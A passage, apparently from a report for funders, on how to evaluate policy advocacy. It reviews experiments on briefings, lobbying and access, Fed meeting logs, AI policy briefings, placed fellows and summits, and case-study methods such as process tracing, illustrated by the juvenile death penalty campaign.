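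Officials also care about who recommends a program. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc (2025) asked participants (156 policy professionals, according to World Bank slides) to choose between programs whose features varied. Policymakers would accept an effect on school enrollment 5 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the program. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that a local expert's recommendation can make up for weaker results. If so, a funder who sees an official change their mind learns much more about whether the adviser was persuasive than about whether the advice was right.

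### Public support from legislators

Legislators' public positions are easier to observe than their beliefs. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four trials with real lobbyists and real legislation in two US state legislatures. The lobbyists supplied facts that legislators might lack the time to find, such as what a program cost and how many people it helped.

The first trial, in a Southern state, covered 16 bills to benefit veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues briefed one randomly chosen group of legislators in their offices. A staff member from the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave another group the same information. The researchers then checked which bills each legislator cosponsored. The other three trials, in a Northern state, concerned funding for colleges and student aid. Legislators there couldn't cosponsor individual budget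 items, so the researchers counted tweets of support.

| Trial | What the lobbyist provided | Support, lobbyist's group | Support, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, South | Briefings in person on veterans bills | 13.5% | 16.3% |
| 2016, North | A one-page fact sheet by email | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 2017, North | A fact sheet by email and post | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 2018, North | An email with economic forecasts | 0% | 0% |

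None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The staff member did better, with 26.7 percent support. Much of that gap came from chance differences in which bills each group heard about, and adjusting for them shrank it to about 4 percentage points. A year earlier, similar briefings by the same person had raised cosponsorship by about 5 points. Camp and colleagues conclude that information can change legislators' positions, but that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists.

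The null results are weaker evidence than they look. Tweets were so rare that the 2016 difference in the Northern state was about three expressions of support versus six. In the two trials with fact sheets, the control group also got an email asking for a tweet, so the groups differed only in whether they got the sheet. The veteran's group had only 24 legislators, too few to rule out a gain of a few points.

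Random assignment also removes part of what lobbyists do. They would normally concentrate on allies, as Hall and Deardorff predict, and help them draft bills. In these experiments, lobbyists briefed randomly chosen legislators on bills that already existed. In the Northern state, the researchers had to exclude party leaders because the lobbyist needed to contact them regardless of assignment, so the trial left out the legislators the lobbyist most needed.

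Camp and colleagues also describe two trials by other researchers. In one, a phone call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. In the other, lobbyists approached legislators' aides about an education budget item. Legislators' public support for the item rose by 12 percentage points when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner, but not when they talked in the capitol. An annual report would count either conversation as one meeting. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested a separate question, whether a group gets a meeting at all, on 191 congressional offices.

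### What governments actually did

Hjort and colleagues checked whether their session for mayors changed policy. The session covered letters that remind residents to pay local taxes. An experienced local instructor presented the results of earlier trials, showed a sample letter and handed out a short brief. Another 937 mayors at the convention were not invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned mayors and tax officials to ask whether they sent reminders. The interviewers didn't know which municipalities were in which group.

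In the control group, 31.7 percent did. Attending the session raised that by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. Because most of the invited mayors stayed away, the researchers had to work this out indirectly:

effect of attending = difference in adoption between invited and uninvited mayors ÷ difference in attendance

The estimated effect of attending on adoption is roughly 10 percentage points, with a plausible range from about zero to 21. This is the adoption gap of about 4 points divided by the attendance gap of about 0.37.

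About 334 mayors attended the session. If they would otherwise have behaved like the control group, around 140 of their municipalities were sending reminders by the time of the survey, but only about 34 of them because of the session. An organization without a control group could truthfully have reported that about 140 governments it had briefed had the policy.

It is less clear why the session worked. Mayors who attended, and their tax officials, had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, which suggests that the research mattered. The session didn't increase the use of another tax policy, financial incentives for paying on time, so it probably didn't just draw attention to taxes. But Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a plain recommendation, without any evidence, would have worked as well.

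Max Crowley, Taylor Scott and colleagues ran a randomized trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which matches US congressional offices with researchers who can help them with child and family policy. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes an earlier pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis. In the trial, according to Penn State, offices in the program sponsored over 20 percent more bills containing research language than the control group, and their members were no more likely to pick out single statistics or studies to defend a fixed position. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the value offices placed on evidence for understanding problems rose by 7 percent.

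Sponsoring a bill is an action, but it takes little effort. If an office would have sponsored four such bills anyway, a 20 percent increase is less than one extra bill. Research language in a bill also doesn't show that the research changed what the bill would do. Still, this is better evidence than a count of requests or briefings, because the control group shows how much research language to expect without the program.

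Even a government that has tested a policy itself may not adopt it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses behavioral science to improve public services. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter, for example one asking people to pay overdue traffic fines. City staff had helped design the new version and had settled any legal or political objections beforehand. Years later, 14 of the 15 staff members who mentioned the results remembered them correctly, but the cities had adopted the tested change in only 20 of the 73 trials (27 percent).

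| Comparison | Adopted | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Change to an existing letter or message / a new one | 67% | 12% |
| Staff contact still employed by the city / not | 33% | 19% |
| Largest third of effects / smallest third | 38% | 17% |
| Significant benefit / negative result | 30% | 25% |

These trials randomized residents, not cities, so the comparisons are observational. The first gap is by far the largest. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to inertia. Where a city already sent a letter, somebody had the job of sending it and only had to change the wording. Where the trial created a new message, the city usually sent nothing afterwards. The gap remained after the researchers compared departments within the same city and controlled for other features of the trials, which is evidence against the explanation that cities believed more strongly in changes to their existing letters.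 The gap was 55 points, while researchers and practitioners who forecast the results expected 11.

DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city staff what would help them adopt successful changes. Staff put priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. When an official has not acted, another think tank report may therefore do little to help.

### Why some trials changed action

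Brazil's mayors were unusually well placed to use what they learned. They heard the results at most a few months before starting a four-year term, the policy was inexpensive, and they could introduce it without winning a vote in a national legislature. The session also gave them a sample letter. By contrast, the legislators in Camp and colleagues' trials got facts about proposals that others had already written, and could respond at most by adding their name or posting a tweet.

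The 3ie brief gave its readers little to act on because the review it summarized mostly concluded that the evidence was too weak to judge. A week later, its readers scored 1.26 for having changed a policy or practice, on a scale from 1 (no) to 3 (yes), and the placebo readers scored 1.27. The placebo was also a policy brief, so the result shows only that one brief prompted no more changes than another. The actions were also self-reported, and about 5 percent of participants claimed at the start to know of an expert whom the researchers had invented.

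Of the readers who had said they would tell someone about the brief's message, 60 percent reported doing so within a week, while only 26 percent of those who planned to read the full study had read it. Readers were also more likely to say they would send the brief to someone else when a named expert had written the opinion piece. So a brief can be passed on without changing its first reader's mind, and it may eventually reach someone who can use it. On Think Tanks' *Should think tanks write policy briefs?* suggests that a brief can also serve as a reminder of an earlier conversation.

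Personal contact seems to help, but it isn't enough. The veteran met 22 of 24 assigned legislators face to face and had no measurable effect, while a member of the legislature's own staff had one. That effect may have come from the staff member's position, or from that person's skill or standing with the members, since the trial had only one veteran and one staff member. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration combined contact with demand by letting offices ask for help with questions they were already working on. No trial here randomized timing, cost or demand, so these explanations for the different results are informed guesses.

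### From reminder letters to AI rules

Trials that give officials information about AI are rare. DellaVigna and colleagues list one, a study of AI training with 301 Pakistani deputy ministers. The study measured their support for AI in policy, so it doesn't show whether such training changes decisions, let alone whether a brief on the risks of AI would lead to regulation.

The Brazilian result probably overstates what a briefing could do for a contested AI law. Tax reminders had support from several rigorous trials, including two in Latin America, and nobody was lobbying against them. A group proposing that AI developers report serious incidents has no comparable evidence that the rule will work, and the developers can afford to send their own briefings. Even a convinced minister still needs parliamentary time and colleagues' agreement.

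AI policy also involves too few governments to repeat the experiment. The US, for example, has only 50 states. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point difference like the one in Brazil, a trial would need more than 2,000 governments in each group. Even the Brazilian trial had fewer than half that many, which is why its estimate is so uncertain. Researchers can instead randomize legislators within a single parliament, but members talk to one another, and if a briefing reaches the control group through a colleague, the trial will underestimate its effect.

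The 3ie trial gives some reason to expect more from briefs about AI. Its brief worked on people who had no opinion yet, and many of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed had apparently never heard of the risks of superintelligence. An early briefing may shape a lawmaker's first view, as the 3ie brief did for readers who knew little about more nutritious crops. That advantage will probably shrink as more lawmakers take public positions and hear from both sides.

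The results for US cities carry over best to decisions that officials make routinely. A city that already sends AI vendors a questionnaire could add a question about security testing without a new process, while a new AI office would need staff, money and someone to take charge of it. Advisers who want quick changes should probably look for a document that officials already use. Funders should also consider that such a change may have been easy to get, and ask whether it altered what vendors have to do.

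## Studies of access: meetings, convenings and placed staff

Many grantees can't point to a changed document, so they report their meetings instead. A group that reports forty meetings may want its funder to conclude that it reached the right officials, that the officials learned something, or that they decided differently as a result, but each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Where a funder might find it |
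|---|---|---|
| The group got access | Who attended, how senior they were, who asked for the meeting | Public registers, calendars, the invitation |
| The official learned something | A follow-up question, or a later statement that reflects the advice | Emails, speeches, interviews |
| The decision changed | A draft from before the meeting that differs from the final text, and a reason to credit the group | Earlier drafts, testimony from whoever wrote the text |

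### Who gets a meeting

In summer 2013 the political scientists Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, asking each to meet about a dozen of its local members. All these members had donated to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this to only a third of the offices, which the researchers chose at random. It told the rest that the visitors were concerned constituents.

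| Most senior person the office offered | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Mentioning donations made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but a large difference to whom it met. Eight offices offered donors a meeting with the member or a chief of staff, compared with three for constituents. The groups compared were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

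For a funder, the most useful number may be the 43 percent of offices where ordinary constituents got a meeting with someone, since the group sent each office no more than two emails. At that rate, writing to all 435 House offices would produce about 190 meetings, about ten of them with a member or a chief of staff. The rate might be lower for offices of the other party or for a group without local members. Still, it makes the Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings in about two years look less remarkable, except for those where senior staff asked the Center to come back.

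The experiment shows almost nothing about influence. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the share was the same in both groups, and several had offices that never answered the emails. Donors may not have an advantage everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to city governments in five US states and found no evidence that officials treated donors better. But the law generally requires officials to answer such requests, so they have less room for favoritism than a congressional scheduler does.

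### Meetings before a rule appears

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the US Federal Reserve to write new rules for banks and payment companies. The Fed published logs of its staff's meetings with outsiders. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, collected 904 of them to find out whether companies that met the staff did better than companies that didn't.

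A log doesn't show what a company gained, so Libgober used stock prices. If a rule is better for a company than investors expected, its shares should rise soon after the Fed announces it. Some stocks move more than others on an ordinary day, so Libgober adjusted for this:

standardized return = (price after t minutes − price at the announcement) ÷ (σ × √t)

Here σ is how much the stock normally moves in a minute. A return of 0.5 after an hour means the price rose by half a typical hourly movement.

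Half an hour after the Fed announced a proposal, companies that had met with its staff beforehand had an average return of about 0.5. Libgober compared them with competitors that had not met the staff but were most similar in size, political spending and number of lawyers in management. The companies that had met the staff did better by about a quarter of a typical movement, worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion in total. Written comments seemed to matter less, since companies that had commented did no better than their closest competitors after a final rule.

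Libgober's explanation is that agencies have the most freedom early on. For the rule on debit card fees, Fed staff chose a price cap of 12 cents per transaction before the public saw anything. Several Fed governors questioned the choice, the Fed received about 11,000 comments, and a bill to repeal the measure nearly passed the Senate. The final rule kept the cap but raised it to about 21 cents. If this is typical, a group that meets an agency after the proposal can change a number in it but will struggle to change the approach.

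Less senior officials made that choice. Three members of the rulemaking team, including a division head, each attended more than half of the early meetings about the debit card rule, while Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, attended one. Kalla and Broockman ranked officials by seniority, which is reasonable in a congressional office, but a funder who gave extra credit for meeting the chair would have misjudged which conversations at the Fed mattered.

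A total also leaves out when the meetings took place. Listed companies had 614 meetings with the Fed before proposals appeared, 643 during the comment period and 117 after the final rules. Libgober reports that companies that met the staff during the comment period had substantially negative returns, but none of those estimates is as large as its standard error, so the data can't show whether those meetings helped or hurt.

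Libgober calls the results descriptive. Companies chose whether to ask for a meeting, and those that asked may have differed from their competitors in ways the matching missed. This is less worrying because the same companies did no better than their passive competitors on rules they hadn't lobbied on. The comparison could also understate the effect of meetings. If PayPal persuaded the Fed to exempt companies like itself from the debit card rule, a similar company that hadn't met with the Fed would gain too, and the gap between them would shrink.

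The result is harder to apply to think tanks because they have no share price and public interest groups had few of these meetings. A payment company can also give the Fed cost data that staff need to write a rule, while a small AI policy group usually brings arguments and published research.

### What a register can confirm

The Fed's logs show how much a funder could check with a good public record. On 5 August 2010, eleven Fed staff met four people from Visa and two outside lawyers. The log names all seventeen and includes the subject and the public part of Visa's handout, which concerned what debit card programs cost banks. The next month the Fed began to survey 131 banks about their costs, and it later based its price cap on the answers. A funder trying to find out whether Visa's presentation prompted the survey would have a date, a document and seventeen people to ask. The log alone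 isn't enough to tell, because the staff may have already planned the survey.

These logs were unusually good, but they were vague about what visitors had argued and often didn't identify the rule. Libgober had to match them to rules by hand and succeeded with 770 of the 904.

Other registers cover different parts of the process from the British and Chilean meeting records. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires lobbyists for foreign governments to report their meetings with legislators, but domestic groups don't have to. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) uses records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which publish the position each group takes on a bill. Few legislatures do this. Because the positions are recorded before the result is known, a group can't later claim that it had wanted the final version all along. Two California bills that would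 have put lobbyists' position letters online died without a hearing, according to *Half a Billion in Lobbying, Zero Transparency*, an article on the advocacy site Garry's List.

Congress keeps no public register of meetings with its staff. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, wrote in an email that he had shared a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep the document off the public internet. The public learned of this only through Politico's report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final. For work like this, a funder has to rely on the grantee's emails and on staffers who are willing to talk.

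### What officials take away

Alstott later testified to a Senate panel about the dangers of AI. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is better evidence of learning than an attendance list, because Romney described the effect himself. But "underscored" suggests that he was already worried, and the remark doesn't show what he did in response.

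Where a lobbyist talks to a legislator may matter as much as what they say. In a California experiment, lobbyists won more public support from legislators over dinner than in the capitol. Camp and colleagues put the gain at 12 percentage points, but the researchers who ran the experiment put it at over 25 in Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*. The smaller number may be an average over everyone the lobbyists invited, including those who declined, but the researchers also say that most invitations succeeded, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The effect was weakest among legislators whose views were far from the group's. Legislators only had to post on social media, which is much easier than changing a law.

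*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, is a first-hand account of briefings on AI. Orpheus held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks. Cold emails were enough to get the meetings. Most staffers had been too busy to learn much about AI and were grateful for someone who could explain what a language model was. Orpheus thought they would have been much less willing to meet about another subject.

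Orpheus expected most of the impact to come from a small minority of the meetings. About 10 percent of offices said their member was thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a major part in someone else's. Some staffers sent work their office was drafting or introduced Orpheus to colleagues, and two introduced a member of Congress. Only about four staffers seemed both very concerned about human extinction and well placed to help with a bill. If Orpheus is right, most of the conversations in a report of "60 meetings" would have had little effect.

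The account is good evidence that access was easy in the months after ChatGPT made every office feel it had to understand AI. It is weaker evidence that staffers learned anything, since Orpheus points out that they are supposed to be kind and would not tell a visitor that the meeting had wasted their time. It can't show whether the meetings influenced decisions, and Orpheus doesn't claim that they did. Orpheus also worked on the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published that May, and guesses that this contribution mattered over 100 times more than many other projects. A list of outputs would count the statement as one publication. Meetings with congressional staff were still hard to evaluate in 2026, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, written by a participant in a lobbying event run by the campaign group PauseAI.

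### Workshops and summits

Organizers usually describe a convening by who came. In August 2023, 28 congressional staffers attended a three-day workshop at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, according to the law firm Akin's notice *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023). They included aides to a Democratic representative and a Republican senator, and staff from committees on commerce and foreign affairs. The audience was well chosen, but the list doesn't show what the staffers did differently afterward.

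The Brazilian trial of tax reminder letters is a model for testing this, since the mayors' session was also a convening. The organizers of a workshop with more applicants than places could likewise choose participants by lot and call all the applicants a year later. Twenty-eight people are too few to detect a modest effect, so the organizers would have to combine several years of workshops.

International AI summits are much larger and harder to evaluate, because there is only one of each. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that promised cooperation on the risks of advanced AI and further meetings. The declaration itself is an output. What followed can be tied to the summit to varying degrees:

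- The strongest case is the scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel published it in January 2025. Without the summit, some other body might have produced a similar report, but probably not with the backing of so many governments.
- Britain's AI Safety Institute is less clear. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it a week before the summit, and it grew out of a task force that already existed. The summit may have set the deadline, which is a real effect, but smaller than creating the institute.
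- The United States announced its own institute during the summit, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI that had been in preparation for months. Here the summit may have affected little more than the date and place of the announcement.

Both institutes changed their names and priorities in 2025, so even a correct claim of credit would need updating. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their safety institutes in a network, and 16 companies made safety commitments. A tally of summits would count Paris and Bletchley equally, although the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement in Paris in February 2025.

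The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the Swiss government's budget for organizing it at nearly 6 million francs. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Switzerland wants to widen participation in AI, including for developing countries, and to connect rule-making better with science and practical uses. These aims are so broad that the organizers of almost any summit could claim to have met them. Because the summit is still months away, an evaluator could ask governments now what they plan to announce and compare their answers with what they announce in June. Any commitment already planned in early 2027 probably owes little to the two days in Geneva. Advocacy groups that intend to claim credit for the summit could also publish their requests in advance to allow a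 similar comparison.

### Placed staff

Some funders go beyond meetings and pay for people to work inside government. Under a 1970 US law, a non-profit can cover the salary of a fellow in a congressional office or federal agency. In October 2023 Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. It did so through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped to create, and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The placements last one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*

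Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow. Critics told Bordelon that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has an interest, and that the program could turn attention from present harms, such as bias, to speculative ones. Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. According to a 2022 planning document, the program would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, but it also valued ideological diversity. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured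 influence* counted nine fellows who worked for Republicans in Congress and six who worked for Democrats.

The headline about "secured influence" treats the placement as proof of its effect. So does *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarized the Politico story for Fortune as a group "covertly wielding influence". The reporting does establish that fellows had close access, since they worked inside Senate offices, but it gives less evidence that they affected decisions. An Open Philanthropy web page said that fellows would help to draft legislation, and photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. The offices described smaller roles. They said that Senator Todd Young's fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy and that the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and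 research. Offices have a reason to play down outside help, so their accounts don't settle the question either.

A fellow provides free labor to an office that chose to accept it, which is the simplest form of the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe. To estimate the fellow's influence, a funder would need to know what the office would have done without one. It might have left AI to an overworked aide, or taken a fellow from TechCongress or the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which run similar programs. The Commerce Committee later hired its fellow full-time, which is good evidence that the fellow was useful but doesn't show that the fellow changed a bill.

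Camp and colleagues' veterans trial somewhat supports the idea that insiders are more persuasive, since legislators responded more to a staff member than to an outside advocate. But the staff member's adjusted effect was only about 1.3 times its standard error, which is too uncertain to rely on alone. The staff member also wasn't paid by a foundation with views on the bills. A better test would compare offices that asked for a fellow and got one with similar offices that asked but didn't get one.

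If Open Philanthropy really had no say in where fellows went or what they worked on, as its defense holds, it can't count an amendment that a fellow drafted as the result of its own advice. It can still reasonably claim that Congress had more staff who understood AI.

### When a meeting is good evidence

A meeting is much stronger evidence of influence when the official asked for it and then made a specific request, especially if that official was about to draft a policy text. Meetings that a group requests are weaker evidence because cold emails are enough to get into many offices.

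A staffer's request has to be specific to the group to count as evidence of influence. Many staffers asked Orpheus whether there was draft legislation, which may be what they ask every visitor with a policy idea. A few showed Orpheus, an outsider, their own office's unfinished text and could act on the answer. If a staffer asks, "Would this definition cover open models?", and the next draft has a different definition, the funder has the question, the answer and two drafts to compare. It can then ask the staffer whether anyone else had raised the same point.

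A grantee could keep this record with little effort. For each meeting, it could note who proposed it, whether a draft already existed, and what the official asked for and when, and it could save the email. Most entries will contain no request, and a grantee that hides those entries gives its funder a worse estimate of how often its meetings matter.

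## Case-study evaluations: how they work and what they found

Evaluators who do case studies start from one decision and work backward to its causes. If an official asks a group a question and the next draft of a bill changes, the group may have caused the change, but evaluators still have to check other possible causes. They have several methods, which differ mainly in how thoroughly they check for those other causes.

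### Ruling out other causes

The evaluation theorist Michael Scriven modeled one method, general elimination, on detective work. The evaluator lists every possible cause of a decision and works out what traces each would have left. If a ministry copied a clause from a foreign law, for example, the foreign law should contain similar wording, and someone in the ministry should remember reading it. The evaluator crosses off the causes whose traces are missing. Scriven meant the method to establish causes beyond reasonable doubt, according to White and Phillips (2012, *Addressing attribution of cause and effect in small n impact evaluations*).

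Policy decisions rarely allow that much certainty. The evaluator can only eliminate causes that are on the list, and a cause may have left traces only in a private conversation. If two causes survive, the method doesn't show how much each one mattered.

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, starts from the organization's own theory of change. The evaluator writes down each step from the group's work to the decision, collects evidence on every step, and drafts an account of how the group contributed. The evaluator then looks for the weakest parts of the account, collects more evidence on them and revises it. White and Phillips list four conditions for accepting the result:

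1. The theory of change is reasonable.
2. The group did what it had planned.
3. Each expected result happened.
4. The evaluator has ruled out other influences or worked out how much they mattered.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. A group could plan a briefing for ministers, hold it, hear that the ministers found it useful and see the law pass. It would meet the first three conditions even if the law had already been certain to pass.

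### Process tracing and its tests

Process tracing checks each step of a claim against rival explanations. The hoop test is one of its four tests:

| Test | If the evidence is there | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The claim gains a little support | The claim loses a little support |
| Hoop | The claim survives, with little extra support | The claim is probably false |
| Smoking gun | The claim is probably true | The claim loses little support |
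| Doubly decisive | The claim is probably true | The claim is probably false |

In the Bayesian form, the evaluator gives each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio, as a funder can do with a count of meetings. In an invented example, an evaluator starts with a 30 percent chance that a group's memo led a ministry to add a clause on reporting AI incidents. The clause is missing from every draft written before the memo. The evaluator thinks the chance of this is 95 percent if the memo was the cause and 60 percent if it wasn't, so the estimate rises to 40 percent. Then the evaluator finds an email into which the drafter pasted a paragraph from the memo. The chance of finding such an email is only 30 percent if the memo was the cause, since people delete emails, but 2 percent if it wasn't, so the estimate rises to 91 percent. If the evaluator had searched and found no such email, the estimate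 would have fallen only from 40 to 33 percent.

Evaluators can easily mistake weak evidence for a smoking gun. White and Phillips give the example of a leading politician using a slogan from a campaign by the aid charity Oxfam. But politicians also borrow popular slogans to promote decisions they have already made, so this could happen fairly often even if the campaign had no influence.

The method also has a limit that better evidence won't remove. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, published by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) in London, explains that process tracing can show how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate the net effect. The evaluator in the example could be 91 percent sure that the memo led to the clause and still not know whether the ministry would have added a similar clause a year later without the memo.

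*Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2016) recommends combining the two methods. Contribution analysis sets out the steps to check, and process tracing's tests show how much each piece of evidence should change the evaluator's mind. The combination worked better than either method alone in an evaluation of a program to improve girls' results at school. That outcome was easier to observe than a minister's reasons for a decision.

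### Collecting claims and asking insiders

Advocacy groups often change their plans when politics changes, so an evaluator who checks only the original goals may miss what they achieved. Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed outcome harvesting for such cases. The evaluator first uses the group's staff and documents to identify changes in other people's behavior. For each change, the evaluator and staff briefly describe who did what differently, when and where, and how the group contributed, in enough detail for others to check. They would write "in March the committee's counsel added a whistleblower clause after receiving our draft" rather than "officials became more aware of AI risks," which is too vague. The evaluator then asks people outside the group who know about the change whether the description is accurate.

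Outcome harvesting is better for finding claims of influence than for testing them. It is good at finding results that nobody planned, but it starts with changes the advocacy group noticed and wants credit for, and the group often suggests the outsiders who check them.

Evaluators at the Harvard Family Research Project created the bellwether method partly to get franker answers. They interview influential people who have to follow many policy issues, such as senior legislative staff, journalists and business leaders, and choose at least half of them from outside the issue being evaluated. Interviewees hear only that the conversation is about policy. The evaluator asks which issues they expect the government to act on, and brings up the issue of interest later if they don't mention it. Nobody tells them which group is being evaluated, so they have no reason to flatter it.

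If several interviewees bring up the licensing of AI developers unprompted and credit the same group with the idea, that is better evidence of influence than a compliment to the group's director. But the method mainly measures how prominent an issue or group is, so it would probably miss an adviser who worked quietly with one drafter. In a field as small as AI policy, interviewees may also guess who sent the evaluator.

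### The campaign against the juvenile death penalty

One of the best-known advocacy evaluations concerns a campaign to influence the US Supreme Court. In 2002, in *Atkins v. Virginia*, the Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, partly because most states had already rejected the practice. Opponents of the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18 saw that they could use the same argument and formed a coalition. In January 2004 the Court agreed to hear *Roper v. Simmons*, the case of a Missouri man sentenced to death for a murder he committed at 17. On 1 March 2005 the Court ended the juvenile death penalty by five votes to four.

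In between, according to Conner and Williams's 2005 history of the campaign, the coalition lobbied state legislatures, ran a media campaign with the message "Kids are different," and recruited organizations to file 16 amicus briefs, which are arguments that outsiders submit to a court. Three foundations paid $1.55 million for this final push. One of them, Atlantic Philanthropies, then hired the firm of Michael Quinn Patton, a prominent evaluator, to find out whether the money had made a difference. The evaluation cost $196,000, according to Atlantic Philanthropies' grant record, *Ending the Juvenile Death Penalty*.

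*Advocacy Impact Evaluation* (Patton, 2008) describes the study without naming the case and puts the campaign's cost at over $2 million. Patton's team interviewed 45 people, some more than once, including the lawyers who had argued each side before the Court. The team also read hundreds of documents, including the briefs, the Court's opinions, more than 20 scholarly works on the Court, and confidential campaign files. No interviewee knew the whole story, and their accounts of the same events differed, so the team compared them with one another and with the documents.

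Patton used general elimination and considered two main rival explanations. One was that the justices had decided entirely on the law and their existing views. The other was that other outside influences had mattered more than the final push. Patton judged that the preponderance of the evidence supported neither and concluded that the final push "contributed significantly to the Court's decision."

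The interviews with opposing lawyers are a strength, since the losing side had no reason to flatter the campaign. But preponderance of the evidence is a lower standard than the one Scriven had in mind, and the most important evidence was missing because the justices deliberated in private. Patton acknowledges that evaluators can only speculate about those discussions until a justice or a clerk talks.

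Both rival explanations are also stronger than Patton's short account suggests. Youth Today's *News Briefs* (2002) reported that Justices Stevens, Ginsburg and Breyer called in August 2002 for the Court to take up the issue, well before the final push. According to Conner and Williams, four justices wanted to address it by the time the Court took the case, so the outcome depended on Anthony Kennedy and Sandra Day O'Connor. Both had voted to allow juvenile executions in 1989 and joined the majority in *Atkins*. In 2005 Kennedy wrote the opinion that ended the practice, and O'Connor dissented. Their earlier votes don't explain why they split, which counts against a simple version of the first rival explanation. The campaign doesn't explain it either, because both justices received the same briefs. Campaigners had thought O'Connor was especially interested in what the states were doing.

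Other factors also influenced the ruling. Fagan and West show in *The Decline of the Juvenile Death Penalty* that death sentences for juveniles had been falling since 1994. Missouri's supreme court had already ruled for Simmons, partly because such sentences were so rare. The Court had supplied the legal argument in *Atkins*. Kennedy's opinion used the main points in the coalition's briefs, but the lawyers for Simmons would have made most of them anyway, so the match is closer to a hoop test than to smoking-gun evidence of the coalition's influence.

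The evidence is much better for one of the smaller steps. South Dakota's house passed a ban on juvenile executions by two votes in early 2004, and a coalition organizer told Conner and Williams that student volunteers had changed two legislators' minds. If that is right, the bill would have failed without the students. An evaluator could check by asking the two legislators. Youth Today's *Behind the Death Penalty Ban* describes a similar step in Wyoming, where a psychiatrist who traveled with a plastic model of a brain helped convince lawmakers that adolescents are different. But by Conner and Williams's count, these two states only raised the number that banned the practice from 29 to 31, and 30 had been enough in *Atkins*. So the campaign probably changed at least one state's law, but it is unclear whether that changed Kennedy's vote.

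The verdict also leaves out the size of the contribution. About 70 prisoners escaped execution because of the ruling. As a hypothetical, if the final push raised the chance of winning from 70 to 80 percent, it saved seven of them on average, at nearly $300,000 each. If it raised the chance from 79 to 80 percent, the cost was nearly $3 million each. "Contributed significantly" could describe either case, and a foundation deciding whether to fund another campaign would want to know which was closer.

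Outsiders also cannot check how Patton eliminated the rival explanations. The coalition had kept a low profile, and its members feared that publishing the report would alert opponents and harm their work in the states. The participants agreed to circulate it only on paper, to people who had run or funded the campaign, and to reconsider the restriction each year. AI policy groups that advise officials privately would have the same reason to keep an evaluation secret, and only their funders could then judge it.

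### What Oxfam's reviews found

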